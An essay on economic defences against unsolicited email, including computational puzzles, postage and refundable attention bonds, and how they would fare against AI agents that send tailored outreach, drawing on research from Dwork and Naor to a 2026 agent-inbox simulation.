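Suppose each enquiry costs the flat owner an extra dollar, about what two minutes of a plumber's time is worth. He then stops at nine quotes instead of 49, as he would if he cared about the plumbers' time as much as his own money. The charge limits his enquiries without anyone having to read his emails and decide whether they are reasonable.

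Researchers have proposed collecting this charge in computing time, as postage, or as a deposit that the recipient may keep.

### Computing time

*Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (Dwork and Naor, 1992) proposed requiring a sender's computer to solve a puzzle for each message. One of the two researchers had just come back from a short vacation and found 241 messages.

The sender's computer condenses the message, the time and the recipient's address into a number, solves a puzzle based on that number and attaches the answer. The recipient's mail program checks the answer and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date. A sender can't reuse an answer for another recipient, because a different address produces a different puzzle.

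The puzzle must be fairly slow to solve and very quick to check, and solving thousands at once must not reduce the work per message. The simplest one in the paper is to find a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by a prime. If the prime is 23 and the remainder is 13, then 6 works, because 6 squared is 36, which is 13 more than 23. With a prime about 300 digits long, finding the answer takes roughly a thousand multiplications using known methods, but checking it takes only one.

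Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, suggest making the sender's computer solve a puzzle that takes about ten seconds for each message. A person writing to a stranger would hardly notice the delay, but one computer could send no more than 8,640 messages a day. Dwork and Naor would let each recipient exempt a list of frequent correspondents from the puzzle. Conference organisers could pay an authority with a secret shortcut to solve the puzzles for their whole mailing.

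Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They estimated that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. A spammer's computer cost about a dollar a day to run, and the spammer would want to earn another dollar from it. At a tenth of a cent per email, which advertisers had paid in the past, the spammer would have to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in two dollars. To hold the computer to that number, the puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds.

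Spammers can also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, with a puzzle lasting almost six minutes for each email. That daily limit is only about four times what the average honest machine sent, and many people send far more than the average. Laurie and Clayton checked the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limits would have stopped between 0.6% and 1.6% of them from sending their usual mail. Many people switch on a computer shortly before they write, so they don't have all day to solve puzzles. When the limits were calculated hourly, the share rose to between 5% and 13%.

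According to CircleID, Dwork later agreed that hijacked machines made the scheme unusable. Others tried to make it workable. Adam Back, who invented the widely known puzzle system hashcash, objected that the calculation left out the option of requiring puzzles only for first contact. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, replied that this might change the result but would add many complications. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring puzzles only for messages that a filter has already flagged. That would spare most honest senders, but also most AI agents, because filters seldom flag a polite, tailored letter.

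AI agents weaken the case for puzzles further, because their operators already pay for computing. The six-minute puzzle, the harshest that Laurie and Clayton considered, costs about 0.4 cents to solve on a machine that costs a dollar a day. It would add only a tenth to the price of the phishing tool's emails, which cost four cents each in model fees. A puzzle that cost a dollar to solve would occupy the same machine for a day, so the flat owner would need three days to write to three plumbers.

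Tokens are a poor substitute for a puzzle. A recipient can't check how many the sender bought, and their price may fall. Spending more on tokens also buys a more convincing letter, which may take the recipient longer to dismiss.

### Postage

Bill Gates once suggested that charging a penny or less per email would hardly trouble people who send a few messages a day but would deter anyone who sends millions. He was probably right about the spammers of the time. At a penny per message, the pharmacy campaign on the Storm network, which earned less than $3,000, would have cost about $3.5 million to send. ColonistOne's 2,150 letters, however, would have cost $21.50.

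Heer, who gets AI-written pitches every day, thinks email should have had "digital postage for a nominal fee" from the start. But a nominal fee would probably not have stopped the sender who wrote to him three times about three different apps. Postage would have to be closer to a dollar than a penny to deter tailored letters, and at that price it would start to affect ordinary people too.

*Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments on email postage. Yale Daily News describes a crossword game in which some players paid a flat rate for email and others paid per message. Charging per message led people to send fewer messages, and recipients read a larger share of them. But the players also earned less, perhaps because the charge discouraged some helpful messages.

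Kraut and colleagues had also expected recipients to use postage to judge which messages mattered, but recipients took no notice of how much the sender had paid. By contrast, *Synthetic economy to tackle email overload* (Ascher, 2008) reports a trial in a large company where office workers could attach amounts of a virtual currency to their emails. The amount significantly affected how quickly colleagues opened them.

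The results may differ because the office workers knew each other and traded the currency among themselves. Colleagues also share many goals, so a message that matters to the sender probably matters to the recipient. That isn't true of strangers, since a high payment from an unknown company shows only that the company expects to make money from the recipient.

Who receives the postage also matters. When Yahoo and AOL planned to charge bulk mailers for direct access to inboxes, the economist Marshall Van Alstyne told BU Today that the plan would reduce fraud but increase advertising. Advertisers would pay the mail provider, while readers would still lose time to the ads. A Cato Institute article by one of Kraut's collaborators proposed voluntary postage that goes to the recipient instead.

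The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Matthew Funk made a similar proposal for phone calls in *Marketing Privacy* (2003). Telemarketers would pay the people they call, at a price that each household sets. If a household asks for $3 and a caller has a 2% chance of a sale worth $100, the call is worth only $2 to the caller, who won't make it. This gives people more choice than a do-not-call registry, which lets them refuse sales calls in general but not accept them for a price. The scheme would also handle AI callers well, because the price depends on what the household's time is worth and doesn't fall when calling gets cheaper.

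### Attention bonds

Postage costs the sender the same whether or not the recipient wants the letter. *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006) instead proposes an attention bond, a deposit that the sender puts up and the recipient may keep or return.

The recipient first announces how large a bond she requires from strangers. A sender who wants to reach her posts that amount with the message, and mail without a bond never arrives. After she has read the message, she alone decides what happens to the money. Adapted to the letters used above, the condition for sending is:

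p × v > c + q × b

Here b is the size of the bond, q is the chance that the recipient keeps it, and the other letters mean the same as before. Suppose each message in a mailing costs one cent to send and has a 0.5% chance of gaining the sender $20, and recipients keep the bond 90% of the time. Each message then gains the sender ten cents on average, or nine cents after the cost of sending. The expected loss on the bond is 90% of its size, so any bond larger than ten cents makes the mailing lose money.

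A bond can also bring back the signal that effort used to provide. In the earlier example, a careful seller has a 50% chance of a $25 sale and a careless one has a 1% chance, and both write when a letter costs four cents. Suppose the recipient also requires a $1 bond, and keeps it from 10% of careful senders and 90% of careless ones. The careful seller still writes, because he expects to pay 14 cents in total for a chance worth $12.50. The careless seller gives up, because he would expect to pay 94 cents for a chance worth 25 cents.

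ColonistOne would have had to risk $2,150 at a dollar per letter. If the 60 or so researchers who replied had returned the money and everyone else had kept it, the letters would have cost its operator about $2,090. He actually spent $250 to $310 on running the agent over that period. The higher cost might have led him to question the purpose of the letters.

The bond works without anyone recognising spam in advance. A filter must infer from the text whether a message is welcome, but the sender already knows its purpose. Loder and colleagues show that a bond can do better than a perfect filter. Suppose a message is worth $5 to the sender and nothing to the recipient, and reading it takes $1 of her time. A perfect filter would block it. If she reads it and keeps a $2 bond, she gains $1 and the sender gains almost $3.

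Recipients can also use the size of the bond to show how much outreach they want. A plumber with an empty week could require no bond, or even offer to pay for enquiries, and raise the bond once she is busy. This is more flexible than a limit on messages, because a customer with an urgent leak can still reach her by risking a few dollars.

However, recipients may set the bond too high. Suppose that the value of messages to their senders is spread evenly between nothing and $4, that the average message is worth 50 cents to the recipient, and that reading it takes a dollar's worth of time. If we ignore the cost of sending, the best charge for senders and recipients combined is 50 cents, the recipient's average net loss per message. That charge would stop one message in eight. But a recipient who keeps every bond makes the most money by charging $2.25, which would stop more than half of the messages,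 including many that were worth sending.

### Inboxes for AI agents

Recipients may soon have their own agents do the first reading of mail from strangers. Sreedhar, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *The Inbox as a Coordination Primitive for LLM Agent Societies*, simulated up to 16,000 agents that wrote to each other. Attention is scarce for an agent too, because every message it reads uses tokens and takes up space in its context, the text its language model can work with at one time.

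In the simulations, messages waited in an inbox outside the recipient's context, and each recipient had a private rule for choosing which to read. One rule put the newest messages first, while another favoured those closest to the recipient's published interests. A third let the language model choose after seeing one line from each message. Under "paid mail first", senders could attach a refundable deposit to move ahead of those who hadn't. A sender got the deposit back if the recipient read and answered the message, and otherwise lost it.

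In one experiment, 24 agents shared an interest, and another agent had to find ten of them before its request expired. The researchers deliberately added so much junk that an agent reading mail in order of arrival would never get to the request, so the failure of that method isn't much of a finding. With a good directory and paid mail read first, the request reached about 60% of the right agents, whether there were 1,000 agents or 16,000.

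Deposits worked less well when unwanted messages carried them too. In another test, only one of 32 messages mattered, and eight of the others also had deposits. Reading messages with deposits first, an agent always found the right one if it could read 16 messages, but only 39% of the time if it could read four. Letting the model choose which messages to read raised that to 77%, though it used nearly five times as many tokens as an agent that was handed the right message. When attackers matched the required deposit, reading messages with deposits first was no better than reading in order of arrival. When they doubled it, no genuine request got through.

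These results support deposits as a cheap way to sort mail, at least while few unwanted senders pay them. They don't show whether a deposit deters careless senders, the main claim for attention bonds, because the simulated senders didn't weigh the deposit against their potential gain. The number of simulated agents is also less impressive than it sounds, because agents with the same information shared one answer. A simulation of 16,000 agents needed only 6 to 23 calls to a language model.

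### Who can afford to write

The attackers who doubled their deposits illustrate the common objection that a price lets rich senders buy access to recipients. A company that expects $4 from each email will risk $1, and a campaign group with a large budget may not need to make a profit. One answer is that the recipient gets the money and can ask for more if a dollar doesn't make up for her time. Treating everyone who posts the required bond equally also helps, because a larger bond then doesn't buy a better place in the queue. Even then, a sender's willingness to post a bond depends on its wealth as well as the value of the message.

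The same bond may keep out people the recipient would like to hear from. John Levine, who blogs about internet and email policy, points out in *Attention Bonds* (2008) that a couple of dollars would be a large part of a week's spending money for someone at a cybercafe in Ghana or Nepal. Many such people had no bank account to pay it from. Making the bond refundable doesn't easily solve this problem, because the sender needs the money before the recipient can return it.

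Waiving the bond for known contacts solves part of this problem. Under Loder and colleagues' scheme, a recipient who likes a stranger's message can add the sender to a list, and later messages need no bond. A student would then have to find the money once for each professor, not for each email. A university could also let students from other universities write without a bond, though this would favour people with institutional support, as introductions do now. Giving each person a few free first messages a month would be fairer, but it would need a reliable way to tell people apart, or one sender could claim the allowance many times.

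Exempting approved senders from the bond barely weakens the protection, since an agent that writes to each stranger once won't be on anyone's approved list. Nearly all of ColonistOne's letters would still have needed a bond. Levine objected in 2008 that email had no workable way to stop senders from forging an approved address. The checks that Gmail and others now require of bulk senders make forgery harder. Levine also argued that once providers can verify senders, they can judge them by reputation and don't need bonds. That works for bulk mail, but providers can learn little from the reputation of a new domain that sends 23 tailored letters a day.

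### What if recipients keep every bond?

A recipient who enjoys a letter can still keep the dollar and put the sender on her list. Loder and colleagues give four reasons she might return it. Returning the money shows that she wants to continue the conversation. It can also give her a reputation for fairness, which encourages other good senders to write. If senders can choose between several recipients, they will prefer those who ask for less. And two people who expect to write to each other often may not bother to collect.

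These reasons are stronger for a plumber than for a famous professor. A plumber who kept every customer's dollar would soon lose enquiries to her competitors, but the professor may have no close substitute, and most of the strangers who write to her will never do so again. If she keeps every bond, q is 1 and the bond becomes ordinary postage. It still deters careless senders, but sincere ones pay too. Loder and colleagues mention that the money could go to a charity or the government. The recipient would then gain nothing by keeping the bond, but she would also no longer be paid for her time.

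Some people might publish an address only to collect bonds. Levine warned of scams that trick people into writing, and agents could make these much easier to run. A fraudster could set up dozens of websites for plumbers who don't exist and keep a dollar from every agent that sends an inquiry. Lim (2008), in *Zombies May Mean Attention Bonds Will Not Cure Spam*, doubts that bonds can work when criminals control other people's computers. Presumably a hijacked computer, or a hijacked agent with a wallet, could spend its owner's money on bonds. The owner would probably notice missing money sooner than stolen computing time, and a spending limit would reduce the loss.

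### Starting without everyone

A recipient who asks for a bond before most senders can post one may stop hearing from strangers. Levine also thought the payment system would cost many billions of dollars. In 2008 PayPal handled about 500,000 payments a day, and he estimated that bonds on one email in a hundred would require about a thousand times as many.

Supporters have suggested ways to start without requiring everyone to take part. Back didn't require hashcash from anyone at first, and used it only to stop filters from discarding good mail by mistake. Similarly, a stranger could post a bond to reach the inbox, or go through the usual filters without one. Loder and colleagues' *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004) argues that getting paid gives recipients a reason to join. The blog Interfluidity describes how famous people could publish their real addresses and control how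 much mail they get by charging for it.

Sreedhar and colleagues' simulations suggest that reading paid mail first would be useful for direct messages even if only some agents did it. In a network of 1,005 agents, half of which followed this rule, requests sent directly found 42% as many of the right agents as they did when every agent followed it. When agents had to pass requests along, the figure fell to 5%, because a single agent that ignored the deposit could break the chain. The 42% figure is more relevant here because most unsolicited outreach goes straight to the recipient.

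An agent platform could require deposits on its own, because it already bills its users. If iLands held 500 of its tokens, worth about 50 cents, as a deposit for each email to a stranger, a new agent with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens could write to six to twenty people before it ran out. Recipients could return the deposit through a link in the email, so an agent whose emails people liked could keep writing. The platform shouldn't keep the forfeited tokens, because it would then make money from unwanted emails.
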